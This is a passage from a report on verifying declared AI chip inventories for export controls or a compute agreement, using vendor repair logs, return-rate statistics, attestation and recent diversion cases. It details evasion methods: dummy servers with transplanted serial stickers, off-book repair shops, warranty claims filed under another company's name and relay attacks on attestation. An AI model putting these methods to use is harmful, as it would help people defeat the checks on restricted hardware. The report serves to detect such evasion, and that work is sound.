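The typing errors produce 20 mismatches, because each wrong number in the declaration leaves its correct form unmatched on the vendor's side. A program can suggest pairs by finding numbers that differ in one digit or have two neighboring digits swapped. But resemblance is weak evidence when serial numbers run in sequence. In a block of 10,000 consecutive numbers, each number differs from 36 others by a single digit. If all 750 vendor-only numbers came from one such block, an invented number from the same block would, on average, resemble nearly three of them. So the holder should send a photograph of the label, or the serial number as software reads it, before the verifier accepts a mismatch as a typing error.

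The 140 returned modules reflect the same spreadsheet error as the first example. The holder installed the replacements but never removed the old serial numbers. The RMA log links each old number to a new one, and the vendor has a receipt for every returned module, so a program can resolve all 280 mismatches without asking the holder. These errors don't change the size of the fleet.

The vendor still associates the 400 resold modules with the holder because it shipped them there and nobody told it about the sales. The verifier should remove them from the vendor's list only if they were in the register that the holder signed beforehand and the paperwork names a buyer. It should also contact a random sample of the buyers. If 20 of the 400 sales were invented, a sample of 60 would expose at least one about 96 percent of the time, provided that the supposed buyers answer honestly. The real buyers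 should now be declaring these modules themselves. If a buyer is in a country outside the agreement, the verifier probably can't trace the modules any further.

The holder should have declared the 150 spares and modules in transit. Declaration rules often miss modules in transit because the vendor has already shipped them and the buyer hasn't unpacked them. A simple fix is to make the buyer declare each module from the day the vendor ships it. A holder can easily claim to have spares, so the verifier should ask to see them. The verifier can also check a month later whether the modules in transit arrived.

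That leaves 50 modules, or about 0.25% of the fleet. Although that share is small, the verifier should keep asking about the modules if they are H100s, because 50 is more than three times the number that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement would let anyone keep outside monitored facilities.

The assembly record can help explain missing chips. If 48 of 50 missing chips left the factory in the same six servers, then six whole servers are missing, and someone should remember where they went. If the 50 came from 50 different servers, it is more likely that an engineer swapped in spares without recording it.

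The verifier should ask about the 50 unmatched serial numbers without revealing which ones they are. It could mix them with 150 that matched and ask the holder for the location and history of all 200 chips. A dishonest holder would then have to guess which answers the verifier can check. Meanwhile, the verifier can search other vendors' records and other holders' declarations for the unmatched numbers.

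Thirty days is probably long enough for a reply. After that, an inspector should visit and look for the modules. The verifier should refer any that are still missing to a national regulator or, under a treaty, to the body that handles suspected violations.

### A support request from another country

Suppose one of the 50 is module 3107, which the vendor shipped to the holder in March 2025. If the verifier knew only that the module was missing from the declaration, the reason would probably be poor bookkeeping. But the verifier then learns that a company in another country asked the vendor for support in October and quoted 3107 as the serial number.

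A rough calculation with invented figures shows how much such a request should change the verifier's estimate. Suppose the verifier had thought that 1 in 20 modules like this one had gone abroad. Suppose also that in a given year the new owners ask the vendor for help with 4 in 100 diverted modules, while foreign companies mistakenly quote the numbers of 1 in 10,000 modules that never left, perhaps by mistyping their own. The request is then 400 times more likely if the module went abroad, and the probability that it did rises from 5 percent to about 95 percent. The result depends heavily on the rate of mistaken numbers. If it were 1 in 1,000, the probability would be only 68 percent.

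The verifier can reduce that doubt by finding out whether the foreign company only typed the number into a form or also sent a diagnostic log or the module itself.

A log may also explain more than one mismatch. If it lists eight GPUs and the other seven are also among the 50, the holder has lost a whole server, and 42 modules remain to be explained.

The date of the request affects what the holder did wrong. If the request came in October, the holder was right to leave 3107 off a declaration for December 31, but should have listed the module in its register of sales. If the request came the following February, the holder may have had an undeclared module on December 31 and moved it afterward. The country matters too, since the holder may have simply forgotten to record a sale to a company that could lawfully buy the module, while a sale to one that needed a license is likely to be diversion.

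### Mismatches among matching serial numbers

The verifier should compare the owners, places and dates for the 19,850 matches too, wherever the vendor has a later record of them, because a holder can keep declaring a module after selling it.

Some mismatches don't occur in the worked inventory but would turn up in a larger one.

| What the verifier finds | Innocent explanation | Worrying explanation | What would help settle it |
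|---|---|---|---|
| No vendor has any record of a declared serial number | Typing error | The holder invented it to cover for a module it sold | A photograph of the label, then a visit |
| The vendor shipped a declared module to someone else | Second-hand purchase or refurbished replacement | The holder copied the number from another company's module | The bill of sale and the first owner's declaration |
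| Two holders declare the same module | A sale close to the cut-off date | One of them copied the number | Both holders producing the module on the same day |
| The vendor sent a replacement to an undeclared site | Delivery to a central warehouse | The holder runs modules at a site it is hiding | The delivery note, or a record of a technician's visit |
| Another company asked for service on a declared module | A contractor or leasing company filed the request | A secret sale | The account that opened the case, and the delivery address |
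| A customer requests a repair for a scrapped module | A recycler fixed and resold it | The holder never scrapped it | The recycler's records and the returned module |
| Support began months before the declared purchase | An unfinished data center | The holder was already using the module | Delivery and installation records |

### The Gigabyte rack in Shanghai

In November 2026, reporters and a Taiwanese server builder publicly did this kind of matching on a small scale. Shanghai Shuoyao had pledged a GB300 NVL72 as security for a 96 million yuan ($14 million) loan from Shanghai Innovation Bank. The GB300 NVL72 is a rack with 72 of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, and shipping one to China requires a US license. Documents that reached Chinese regulators that month included the rack's serial number.

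Bloomberg's reporters looked up the number in a public warranty database and found that Gigabyte had built the rack, according to Stan's *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site* (2026). They reported on November 27 that the rack was at a Shanghai data center linked to Alice Huang, who founded the Singapore company Megaspeed. A second borrower, Shanghai Kezhan, borrowed 90 million yuan in late 2025 from a leasing firm owned by a Shanghai government agency. At the time, it described a server with Blackwell chips at the same data center, along with 32 servers containing H200s, an earlier restricted model.

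Gigabyte initially refused to tell Bloomberg who had first bought the rack, citing company policy. It issued a clarification through the stock exchange on November 29, as 顏 reported in *技嘉被點名！彭博追查輝達GB300流入中國 公司急重訊澄清* (2026), and its spokesperson, Vincent Liu, held a press conference the next day. Gigabyte had traced the serial numbers to shipments it made to a Malaysian customer in late 2025, according to the Reuters report in AsiaOne's *Taiwan's Gigabyte traces banned Nvidia chips reportedly in China to Malaysian customer* (2026). DIGITIMES's *GB300現身上海爆牽涉其中 技嘉喊冤「我們也是受害者」* (2026) reports that the machine was a sample and that Gigabyte had obtained US permission to export it.

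Gigabyte said that the equipment should not have ended up in Shanghai and that the company didn't know how it got there. It would not name the Malaysian customer or say whether Megaspeed had ever been a customer. It believed it had since sent the same buyer more small shipments, and promised to stop if it found that the buyer had broken their agreement. AsiaOne reports that no US official or Taiwanese prosecutor had contacted Gigabyte.

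Accounts of the press conference differ on how sure Gigabyte was. Reuters reported that the company had completed its trace. AFP reported in *Taiwan's Gigabyte Probes Reports About Nvidia Server Found in China* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) that the company was still investigating whether the rack in Shanghai was the one it had shipped to Malaysia. Both could be true, since Gigabyte could have matched a number from a document to its shipping file without knowing whether the document described the rack in Shanghai.

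The loan papers show only that a borrower told a bank it had a rack with this serial number. A lender wants collateral it can find and seize, so the borrower has a good reason to give the correct number. But a borrower short of collateral could copy the number of a rack that belongs to somebody else. A verifier would want to see the label on the rack and read the serial numbers of the GPUs inside, because someone could have moved the original GPUs to another machine.

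The export license might identify the buyer. Few companies in Malaysia needed a US license for such chips in 2025, but if Gigabyte did get one, the application should still be in BIS's files and name the parties. Gigabyte has not published the license (Voltgrid News, *Gigabyte Calls Shanghai GB300 NVL72 Rack a Licensed 2025 Malaysia Sample*, 2026).

### What service records might have added

Bloomberg used warranty data only to identify the rack's builder. The match to a Malaysian customer came from Gigabyte's shipment records. Gigabyte announced the match about three days after Bloomberg's report, although it had presumably held the shipment record for a year. Until then, it had lacked a serial number from the place where the rack ended up. TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped* (2026) makes the similar point that serial numbers can show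 where a machine went, but often only after the fact.

A service record could have supplied that number earlier. If the Malaysian customer registered the rack for support, the registration may include an installation address, and Gigabyte could have asked for proof that the rack was there. The rack weighs more than 1.5 metric tons, so a customer would probably ask for parts or a technician rather than return it. Either request would include an address. A diagnostic log could have shown which GPUs were in the rack on a particular day, and perhaps a host name or network address that didn't belong to the Malaysian customer.

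However, there may be no such records. Whoever ran the rack in Shanghai had an obvious reason to avoid Gigabyte's support desk, or to ask for help through a friendly company in Malaysia. Gigabyte has not said whether anyone requested service for the rack. If nobody did, a year without a request for such a complicated machine would have been a modest reason to ask the customer for a photograph.

Gigabyte instead required customers to promise in writing not to divert servers, and told them not to rent computing power to Chinese-backed companies. It now plans to check customers' origins and shareholders as well, according to Voltgrid News. These measures might stop a suspicious sale, but Gigabyte couldn't use them to detect that a rack had moved.

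Suppose the Malaysian customer had also been filing declarations and had continued to list the rack. All 72 GPUs would have matched Gigabyte's shipment records, and the verifier would have found nothing wrong. The loan documents would have exposed the lie because they came from a third party with no interest in helping the customer. A verifier should therefore compare declarations with more than vendor records where it can. Reuters had reported the week before that Chinese central bank records list up to $270 million of AI equipment that companies linked to Alice Huang used to raise money, with much of the equipment at the same data center.

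Vendor shipping dates could also have helped with an older case. In April 2024 Reuters found that Chinese organizations had obtained restricted Nvidia chips through local resellers, in servers made by Gigabyte, Dell and Super Micro. Reuters could not establish whether the resellers had bought the servers before the United States tightened its rules in November 2023. If the reporters had obtained serial numbers, the manufacturers could have looked up when each server shipped. A shipping date after the rules changed would have settled the question for that server, but an earlier date would not have, because the reseller could have acquired the server later.

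### Megaspeed's GPU count

Nobody has shown that Megaspeed sent the rack to Shanghai. According to Voltgrid News, Bloomberg says it has no evidence that the company shipped Nvidia equipment to the site. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says that Alice Huang left in August 2025. The United States nonetheless blacklisted Megaspeed and several related companies in late November over the risk of diversion.

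Earlier that month, Megaspeed had hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its GPUs, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). The census would be close to a declaration, and it would already have a large discrepancy to resolve. Customs data show that Megaspeed imported more than 136,000 Nvidia GPUs between 2023 and late 2025, while Nvidia's records list about 86,000, according to EconoTimes' *Gigabyte Says Blackwell Racks Were Shipped to Malaysia Under an Export License* (2026). If those figures are right, the gap is a thousand times the unexplained remainder in the worked inventory.

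The gap of 50,000 GPUs between the customs data and Nvidia's list does not necessarily mean that GPUs went missing. Customs data can count a shipment twice if it crosses two borders, and Nvidia's list may leave out hardware that Megaspeed bought from server builders. Nvidia says its checks found no sign of diversion. The customs total seems to consist mostly of accelerators rather than cheap parts, because its declared value of more than $4.6 billion averages about $34,000 per GPU.

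Only a list of serial numbers could show which explanation is right. The law firm works for Megaspeed, so a verifier should ask the firm for the full list and compare it with the records of Nvidia and every server builder that supplied Megaspeed. The verifier would have to search under several names. According to trade data reviewed by Reuters, Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary imported Nvidia hardware from suppliers that included Giga Computing, a unit of Gigabyte, so a search for sales from Gigabyte to Megaspeed could miss those shipments.

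## What the number of returns can show

A verifier has no repair record to match for a machine that never breaks, so the value of a return log depends on how often accelerators need replacing. If a company secretly runs 5,000 accelerators, the replacement rate affects how likely it is that at least one of them appears in a vendor's log within a year. If another company declares 20,000 accelerators and returns hardly any, the rate helps the verifier judge whether to suspect that some of them are gone.

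### Six replacements among 1,056 GPUs

Avellar and Grunewald use a replacement rate of about 0.45 percent a year, or nine chips in every 2,000, to argue that data centers could easily send a few more chips to an inspector. The rate comes from Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. Cui, Patke and colleagues (2025), in *Story of Two GPUs*, analyzed error logs from its 448 A100s over 895 days and its 608 H100s over 146 days. Operators replaced four A100s that would not boot and two H100s with memory faults, a total of six replacements in about 1,340 GPU-years of operation.

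Six events are too few for a precise rate. By the usual statistical standard, a true rate anywhere from 0.16 to 0.97 percent would fit them. The rate is 0.36 percent for the A100s alone and 0.8 percent for the H100s, but the H100 figure is based on two chips.

Delta's figure is probably too low for a new commercial cluster because it leaves out the testing period, when staff replaced faulty hardware and critical errors came about ten times as often. In an earlier draft, which covered a somewhat different set of GPUs, Cui and colleagues reported serious memory errors in six of 848 GPUs, mostly during testing, and thought staff had probably replaced them. A vendor's log would include those early returns.

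Delta's GPUs were also used less heavily than most. The A100s averaged 51 percent utilization and the H100s 41 percent, while a cluster training a large model may run above 99 percent for days.

### Why most failures never become returns

Meta's 2024 report on its Llama 3 models implies a much higher rate. During 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s, Meta attributed 148 interruptions to faulty GPUs and 72 to GPU memory. That pace is equivalent to about nine such faults a year for every 100 GPUs, twenty times Delta's replacement rate.

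But Meta counted interruptions, and one GPU can interrupt a job several times without leaving its server. On Delta, Cui and colleagues counted 16,642 critical errors, or nearly 2,800 for every replacement. Many were software errors or cleared after a reset. The H100s also remained usable after 92 percent of serious memory errors, because they can retire a bad row of memory or stop only the affected program.

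Restarting the job often fixes the failure. *Leto* (2026), a paper on recovering from such failures, cites 19 large training jobs at ByteDance in which restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7 percent of failures. In a separate study of 256 GPUs, restarting resolved 73 percent. Some of the remaining failures needed only a reset, not a new GPU.

When a part does need replacing, it may not be the GPU. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) describes a year of running 128 second-hand V100s, an older Nvidia GPU. There were 58 incidents, but only eight required a new part: five CPUs, two network cards and one GPU. The paper gives an annual device failure rate of 6.25 percent, which is all eight parts divided by the number of GPUs. A verifier who mistook this for the GPU failure rate would overestimate GPU returns by a factor of eight.

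Public data on Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips are scarce. When the GB200 NVL72 rack was new, SemiAnalysis' *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* reported that even the most advanced operators could not yet carry out very large training runs on it, partly because of reliability problems. That report is weak evidence of how reliable the racks are today.

Lablup, which makes software for managing GPU clusters, gives a more useful count in *From Detection to Recovery* (2026). It recorded 13 GPU hardware failures among 504 Blackwell B200s over 55 days in late 2025, equivalent to 17 percent a year. Error codes identified the server in ten of these cases, which involved seven servers, including one that failed three times.

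Lablup describes one GPU replacement and gives no total. That GPU had remapped 254 rows of memory without reporting an error code, and then its server stopped detecting it. Nvidia advises customers that they can ignore the correctable errors behind such remappings. So even a verifier with access to all of a company's error codes couldn't reliably predict which GPUs the company will return.

Failure rates can also fall as operators learn. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) reports on a later Meta training job with about 32,000 GPUs. GPU memory caused 155 interruptions and faulty GPU computation caused 50. If each server held eight GPUs, the annual failure rate was roughly 3 percent, a third of the Llama 3 rate. The paper attributes the decline in computation faults to earlier fixes and the quick isolation of malfunctioning GPUs.

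| Source | GPUs | What the source counted | Events | Yearly events per 100 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues | 448 A100s and 608 H100s | Replacements | 6 | 0.45 |
| *DumpsterCluster* | 128 second-hand V100s | Replacements | 1 | 0.8 |
| Lablup | 504 B200s | Replacements described | 1 | 1.3 |
| *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* | About 32,000 | Interruptions from GPU memory or computation | 205 | About 3 |
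| Meta's Llama 3 report | 16,384 H100s | Interruptions from GPUs or their memory | 220 | 9 |
| Lablup | 504 B200s | GPU hardware failures | 13 | 17 |

The replacement counts are tiny but roughly consistent. Most of the twentyfold gap between Delta and Llama 3 probably comes from the difference between counting faults and counting replacements. A verifier should plan around the replacement rates, because a vendor's return log records replacements.

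### Nvidia's warranty spending

Nvidia publishes what returns and warranties cost, but not how many accelerators customers return. According to *U.S. Semiconductor Warranty Expenses* (2026), compiled by the trade newsletter *Warranty Week*, Nvidia paid $81 million in claims in 2024 and $894 million in 2025. AMD's claims rose from $110 million to $238 million over the same period.

Warranty Week's *Discrete GPU Warranty Expenses* (2026) shows that more than half of Nvidia's 2025 total, $511 million, came in the last quarter, which ended in October under Nvidia's accounting calendar. The newsletter attributes the increase to higher sales and more expensive repairs, citing tariffs and a memory-chip shortage.

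Warranty Week puts Nvidia's claims rate for that quarter at 0.90 percent. The claims rate is the cost of claims divided by revenue from product sales, so it can differ from the percentage of GPUs that failed. Suppose a vendor sells 100,000 accelerators for $30,000 each, and 1,000 of them, or 1 percent, fail. If each replacement costs the vendor $7,500 to make, the claims cost $7.5 million on $3 billion of sales, which is a claims rate of 0.25 percent.

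Rapid growth distorts the rate further, because the rate divides the cost of repairing older chips by the sales of newer ones. Nvidia also combines warranty costs with product returns in its accounts, and the total covers gaming cards and networking equipment as well as accelerators, so nobody could work out a return rate for the H100 from it.

The accounts show that customers make a lot of claims, so a vendor's return log should contain plenty of records. They also show that costs can change quickly. Between February and April 2025, Nvidia used $80 million of its warranty and returns reserve, equal to 0.18 percent of revenue. Two quarters later, the claims rate was five times higher. In the quarter that ended in July 2026, Nvidia used $401 million, or 0.42 percent. If the number of units returned varies even half as much, last year's return rate is a poor predictor of this year's.

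A manufacturing defect can cause swings like this. Warranty Week attributes a bulge in Nvidia's claims from 2009 to 2011 to defective laptop GPUs that the company made between May 2007 and September 2008. The newsletter doesn't attribute the 2025 increase to a defect.

Nvidia must know much more about returns than it publishes. In July 2026 it held $2.9 billion for future returns and warranty claims, and to choose that figure it presumably had to estimate how many units of each product would come back. A verifier should ask for those estimates.

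### Would 5,000 hidden chips show up?

The chance that a hidden fleet produces at least one vendor claim in a year is

1 − exp(−N·r·v)

where N is the number of chips, r is the share that need replacing each year, and v is the share of those replacements that the holder requests from the vendor. Multiplying the three gives the expected number of claims. If chips fail independently, the number of claims follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events. The chance of no claims at all is then exp(−N·r·v).

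At Delta's rate, 5,000 chips would need about 22 replacements a year. If the holder goes to the vendor for 10 percent of those replacements, the expected number of claims is 2.25, and the chance of at least one is 89 percent. If the holder goes to the vendor for only 1 percent, the chance falls to 20 percent.

The table gives the chance of at least one claim within a year. The figures in the 9 percent columns are overestimates because they count every Llama 3 fault as a replacement.

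| Hidden chips | r = 0.45%, v = 1% | r = 0.45%, v = 10% | r = 9%, v = 1% | r = 9%, v = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.2% | 2% | 4% | 36% |
| 500 | 2% | 20% | 36% | 99% |
| 5,000 | 20% | 89% | 99% | Over 99.9% |
| 50,000 | 89% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

Return logs are therefore almost useless for finding a small group of chips. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement would allow a group of at most 16 H100s. At Delta's rate, a group of 17 would have only a 7 percent chance of producing a claim in a year, even if its owner reported every failure to the vendor.

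The formula also overstates the chance of a claim from a large fleet, because it assumes that the holder decides separately about each broken chip. A company hiding 5,000 accelerators probably has one repair policy for all of them. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that it uses the vendor for every repair and a 90 percent chance that it never does. The average share of repairs that go to the vendor is still 10 percent, but the chance of at least one claim is about 10 percent instead of the 89 percent the formula gives.

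Such a company could also replace failed chips from its own spares for years. Cui and colleagues estimate that large jobs need about 5 percent extra GPUs to cover downtime. For 5,000 chips that means 250 spares, enough for eleven years of replacements at Delta's rate.

Counting claims for parts other than GPUs raises the chance of seeing at least one claim. Seven of the eight parts that failed in *DumpsterCluster* were not GPUs, and a request for a new CPU or network card can reveal the server's serial number and address. If that ratio held and the holder took 1 percent of all failures to a vendor, the chance of at least one claim from 5,000 chips would rise from 20 to 83 percent. One small cluster of used parts is weak evidence for the ratio, but *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites IBM as reporting that hardware in its AI clusters fails at a rate of 2 to 5 percent a month and that many failures need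 vendor repair. The verifier would need the server builders' repair and assembly records to use these claims.

A claim also helps only if the verifier can tell that the chip is undeclared. A claim filed by a company outside the agreement may look like any other foreign customer's claim, unless the vendor's shipment record or an earlier declaration shows that the chip should be somewhere else.

### When a declared fleet returns too few chips

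The missing-returns test checks for the opposite lie, in which a holder keeps declaring chips it has sold. The sold chips no longer break in the holder's data center, so the holder should return fewer chips than expected.

Suppose a holder declares 20,000 accelerators, the verifier knows that the true annual replacement rate is 0.45 percent, and the holder sends every faulty chip to the vendor. The verifier should expect 90 returns a year. Under a Poisson distribution, an honest holder would return 74 or fewer only about 5 percent of the time, so the verifier could investigate any count of 74 or below. If 5,000 of the chips were gone, the expected number would fall to 67.5, and the test would catch the holder about 80 percent of the time.

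That would be a good test if the verifier knew the return rate. If the only evidence is Delta's six replacements, the true rate could be anywhere from 0.16 to 0.97 percent, and an honest holder might expect anywhere from 33 to 195 returns. A count of 68 is within that range, so it would not show whether the declaration is accurate.

The number of returns is even less useful for estimating how many chips a holder has if annual replacement rates can fall anywhere in the full twentyfold range, from 0.45 to 9 percent. An honest holder with 20,000 chips would return about 90 a year at the lowest rate. A holder who had secretly sold 19,000 of those chips would also return about 90 if the remaining 1,000 failed at the highest rate.

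In-house repair creates the same ambiguity. The verifier sees only the number of returns, which is the number of chips multiplied by the replacement rate and the share sent to the vendor. A holder that fixes half of its faulty chips itself returns as few chips as a holder that has sold half of its fleet. The verifier could ask for the in-house repair log, but the holder writes that log and could falsify it.

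Small fleets can pass the test with no returns. If a holder has 5,000 chips and sends a tenth of its faulty ones to the vendor, it should expect 2.25 returns a year. About one in ten honest holders in this position would have none. Zero returns are suspicious at the 5 percent level only if the verifier expects at least three.

Failures that arrive in groups weaken the test even when the expected number of returns is correct. Suppose the vendor always replaces a whole baseboard of eight modules, so the 90 expected returns arrive as about 11 boards. An honest holder would then fall below the threshold of 74 modules about 31 percent of the time. To reduce false alarms, the verifier could lower the threshold to 40 modules, but the test would then catch the holder with 5,000 missing chips only about 15 percent of the time.

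Counting each board as one event would give the correct false-alarm rate, but it wouldn't restore the lost statistical power, because there are still only about 11 events. Defective batches are harder to correct for. If half of all customers received modules from a bad batch, the average return rate would be too high for the other half, and their fleets would seem to be missing chips even if their declarations were honest.

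### Comparing similar fleets

Comparison with similar fleets is most useful for estimating the unknown replacement rate. A vendor that has sold 200,000 accelerators of the same model would see about 900 returns a year at Delta's rate, enough to measure the average rate to within a few percent. The verifier could then compare the holder with customers whose chips have the same age, production batches, cooling and support contract.

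A fleet's age matters because errors are most common when hardware is new. On Delta, the average time between critical errors rose from 0.15 hours during testing to 1.4 hours in normal operation. A fleet in its third year would look suspicious beside a new one, even if both holders were honest.

Even well-matched fleets will have different return rates. In Lablup's cluster, three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times a server was left out of a large training job, often because operators suspected it was slow. A few bad machines can therefore change the results for a whole site. Suppose the true return rates of comparable honest fleets typically differ from the average by 30 percent, an invented but plausible figure. To keep false alarms to 5 percent, the verifier could investigate only when returns were nearly 50 percent below the average. Declaring more chips wouldn't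 allow a stricter threshold, because the differences between fleets would remain.

Comparing sites that belong to the same holder is more promising, because they often share technicians, spares and a support contract. Suppose a holder declares two similar halls of 2,000 accelerators, and over a year one hall produces nine returns and the other none. If both halls hold 2,000 working chips, the chance that all nine returns come from the same hall is 1 in 256. The verifier doesn't need to know the replacement rate, or how many chips the holder repairs itself, as long as both are the same in the two halls. But the vendor's records must show which hall each return came from, and they won't if the holder sends everything through a central warehouse.

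A suspicious number of returns justifies a check but not an accusation, and the check takes little work. If a quarter of the declared chips are missing, a request to see 16 chosen at random would include at least one missing chip 99 percent of the time. Avellar and Grunewald suggest giving the holder 24 to 48 hours to ship each requested chip to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office. For the holder with 20,000 accelerators, 16 requests would be few compared with the about 90 replacements it already makes each year, and the verifier would have an answer within days.

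## False records, avoided repairs and how to catch them

A holder who knows that a verifier reads repair logs can keep hidden chips out of them or plant false entries. Someone on the vendor's staff could help with either.

### Repair shops in Shenzhen

The simplest way to keep a repair out of a vendor's records is to pay another company to do it. In July 2025 Reuters reported that about a dozen small Chinese companies were repairing Nvidia accelerators, mainly H100s and A100s, which US rules bar from China. One Shenzhen company said it repaired up to 500 a month, tested them in a room with space for 256 servers, and charged 10,000 to 20,000 yuan ($1,400 to $2,800) per chip. Another repaired about 200 a month and charged roughly a tenth of each chip's original price.

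These volumes are surprisingly high. Together the two companies could repair 8,400 chips a year. If chips in China needed repair only as often as Delta's needed replacement, it would take about 1.9 million of them to produce that many repairs. At the Llama 3 fault rate, it would take about 93,000. The companies probably fix many small faults, such as broken fans, that never lead to a replacement. They may also have exaggerated their volumes.

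Losing the vendor's service would do a large holder very little harm. At Delta's rate, a company hiding 5,000 H100s would need about 22 repairs a year. These would cost $30,000 to $65,000 in total, while the chips cost about $155 million. If each repair idled an eight-GPU server for two weeks, the company would lose about 0.1 percent of its computing capacity. Even at the Llama 3 rate, it would pay at most $1.3 million a year and lose just under 3 percent of its capacity, and spares would reduce that loss.

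Nvidia told Reuters that using restricted products without approved support was a nonstarter, both technically and economically. That claim seems wrong for H100s. It is more convincing for the newest racks, which need liquid cooling and parts that a small shop can't easily find. A repair shop also can't fix a failed processor, so the holder would have to buy another on the black market.

Nvidia doesn't service diverted systems, as its spokesperson said again in March (Gerut, 2026, *Supermicro’s cofounder was just arrested for allegedly smuggling $2.5 billion in GPUs*). This policy makes smuggled chips slightly less attractive, but it also gives smugglers no reason to call Nvidia and leave a record. Vendors should at least log the serial number from every service request they refuse and share those entries with the verifier.

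A country that joined an agreement could license independent repairers and make them report the same six fields that vendors report. It could also require holders to keep every scrapped module until an inspector has seen it. Neither rule would apply to repair shops in countries outside the agreement.

A holder can also get warranty service under somebody else's name. Suppose a Malaysian company has secretly sent its servers to Shanghai but still declares them. When a module fails, a courier takes it to Malaysia, and the company files an ordinary warranty claim. The vendor's log then shows the right customer, serial number and address, and the company returns about as many chips as an honest holder would.

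Leasing can have a similar effect without any false claim. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) describes a CBS News investigation that found some Chinese-owned companies in the United States had leased or sold advanced chips to companies in Southeast Asia. If the owner of a leased chip files the repair requests, the vendor may never learn which company is using it.

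Before it ships a replacement, the vendor could require the server's other seven modules to send cryptographic proof of their identity from the declared address. This would make borrowed accounts harder to use, because a holder with an empty data center in Malaysia couldn't easily arrange it.

### Would honest customers stop making claims?

Sharing repair records could also drive honest customers away from vendor repairs. The road safety regulator NHTSA had a similar concern when it kept carmakers' warranty data confidential. An honest holder of 20,000 accelerators might send back 90 a year. Repairing them in independent shops at Shenzhen prices would cost $126,000 to $252,000, a small sum for a company that has $620 million of hardware and strongly values its privacy.

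Most companies would probably keep making warranty claims even if a verifier could see the records. A warranty replacement is free and usually arrives faster than a repaired module, and an outside repair can void the remaining warranty. The verifier already has the company's declaration, so it learns little new about an honest fleet from a return record. Companies would worry more about leaks to competitors and about having to explain innocent mismatches between the records and their declarations.

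No one has measured how many customers would stop using the vendor for repairs if its records were used to check declarations. If honest holders also avoid the vendor, a low number of returns is weaker evidence of missing chips. The verifier could encourage authorized repairs by, for example, promising fewer inspections to holders who use them and waiving penalties for clerical errors that an RMA reveals.

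### Dummy servers and a hair dryer

A holder with no repair records may still have to show its chips to an inspector. *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, describes a case in which prosecutors say smugglers prepared for this with fake servers. In March 2026, prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of the server builder Super Micro; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker.

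According to the indictment, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of Super Micro's servers in 2024 and 2025, claiming to be the end user. A logistics firm then repacked many of them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. The group allegedly diverted $510 million worth of the servers between late April and mid-May 2025.

To deceive Super Micro's compliance team, the defendants allegedly set out thousands of dummy servers, non-working copies of the real ones, where the buyer was supposed to be storing its purchases. Super Micro audited one of the warehouses in August 2025. Some of the dummies later appeared at a warehouse that the Commerce Department was going to inspect. Beforehand, surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker removing labels and serial-number stickers with a hair dryer and attaching them to the dummies and their boxes. One defendant also posed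 as an assistant from the facility's local law firm during the inspection, according to Avellar and Grunewald.

Sun pleaded guilty on October 8 to four counts, including conspiracy to break export controls (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). The court plans to sentence him on September 8, 2027 (Tom's Hardware, *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*). Liaw has pleaded not guilty and left Super Micro's board, and his trial is due to begin in March 2027. Chang had not appeared in court by October. The allegations against Liaw and Chang remain unproven, and Super Micro is not a defendant.

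Repair records might have raised suspicion earlier. If the servers cost about $500,000 each, $2.5 billion would buy 5,000 of them, containing 40,000 accelerators. At Delta's rate, a fleet that size would need about 180 replacements a year. If the buyer returned none, Super Micro should have asked why. The buyer could have answered that the servers were still in their boxes and so hadn't failed. The verifier should then ask why anyone would store $2.5 billion of hardware that quickly becomes outdated.

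### Asking a chip to identify itself

Attestation exposes a dummy server whose genuine sticker could pass a visual check. During manufacture, the chipmaker puts a secret key in each chip and signs a certificate for the matching public key. The inspector sends the chip a new random number, the chip signs it with the secret key, and the inspector checks the signature against the certificate. A forger can't pass by copying the certificate, because signing a new number requires the secret key.

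The inspector also needs the vendor's record of which certificate belongs to which serial number. Otherwise, a holder could present a different genuine chip in place of a missing one. RMA logs should therefore include each chip's certificate as well as its printed serial number.

A dummy could still pass by relaying the random number over the internet to the real chip in China and returning that chip's signature. An inspector on site can prevent this by disconnecting the server from every network and running the test from a laptop. A remote verifier can time the reply instead. Light in optical fiber travels about 200 kilometers in a millisecond, so a message from Kuala Lumpur to Shanghai and back takes at least 37 milliseconds, and a faster reply can't have come from a chip in Shanghai.

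Avellar and Grunewald estimate that a timing system would cost under $1 million for firmware development and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for a network of trusted servers. Nvidia is developing such a system, which will reportedly appear first on Blackwell chips. Chip holders could try to fool it by delaying replies or using unusually fast connections, and it doesn't work on chips in transit or storage.

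Boxed servers are also hard for inspectors to test on site, because an eight-GPU server can draw 10 kilowatts and a warehouse may have nowhere to plug it in. The inspector should be able to pick boxes at random and take them to a data center for testing. Avellar and Grunewald also recommend checking that equipment works, examining stickers for tampering, and comparing company representatives' credentials with a list submitted beforehand.

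### Insiders at the vendor

The Super Micro defendants allegedly had to deceive the company's compliance staff. In the Taiwanese case involving 130 Nvidia B300 servers, prosecutors say a person responsible for checking a customer helped fake the check.

Super Micro's Taiwan office requires an in-person audit for orders of about eight servers or more, according to The Next Web's *Taiwan indicts Nvidia manager over chips shipped to China* (2026). Prosecutors allege that, for a sale to a company called Flying Tiger, an Nvidia manager and a Super Micro employee took unsuspecting colleagues to a data center and concealed that Flying Tiger had never leased enough space there. The Nvidia manager then reported the audit as complete, and Super Micro approved the sale.

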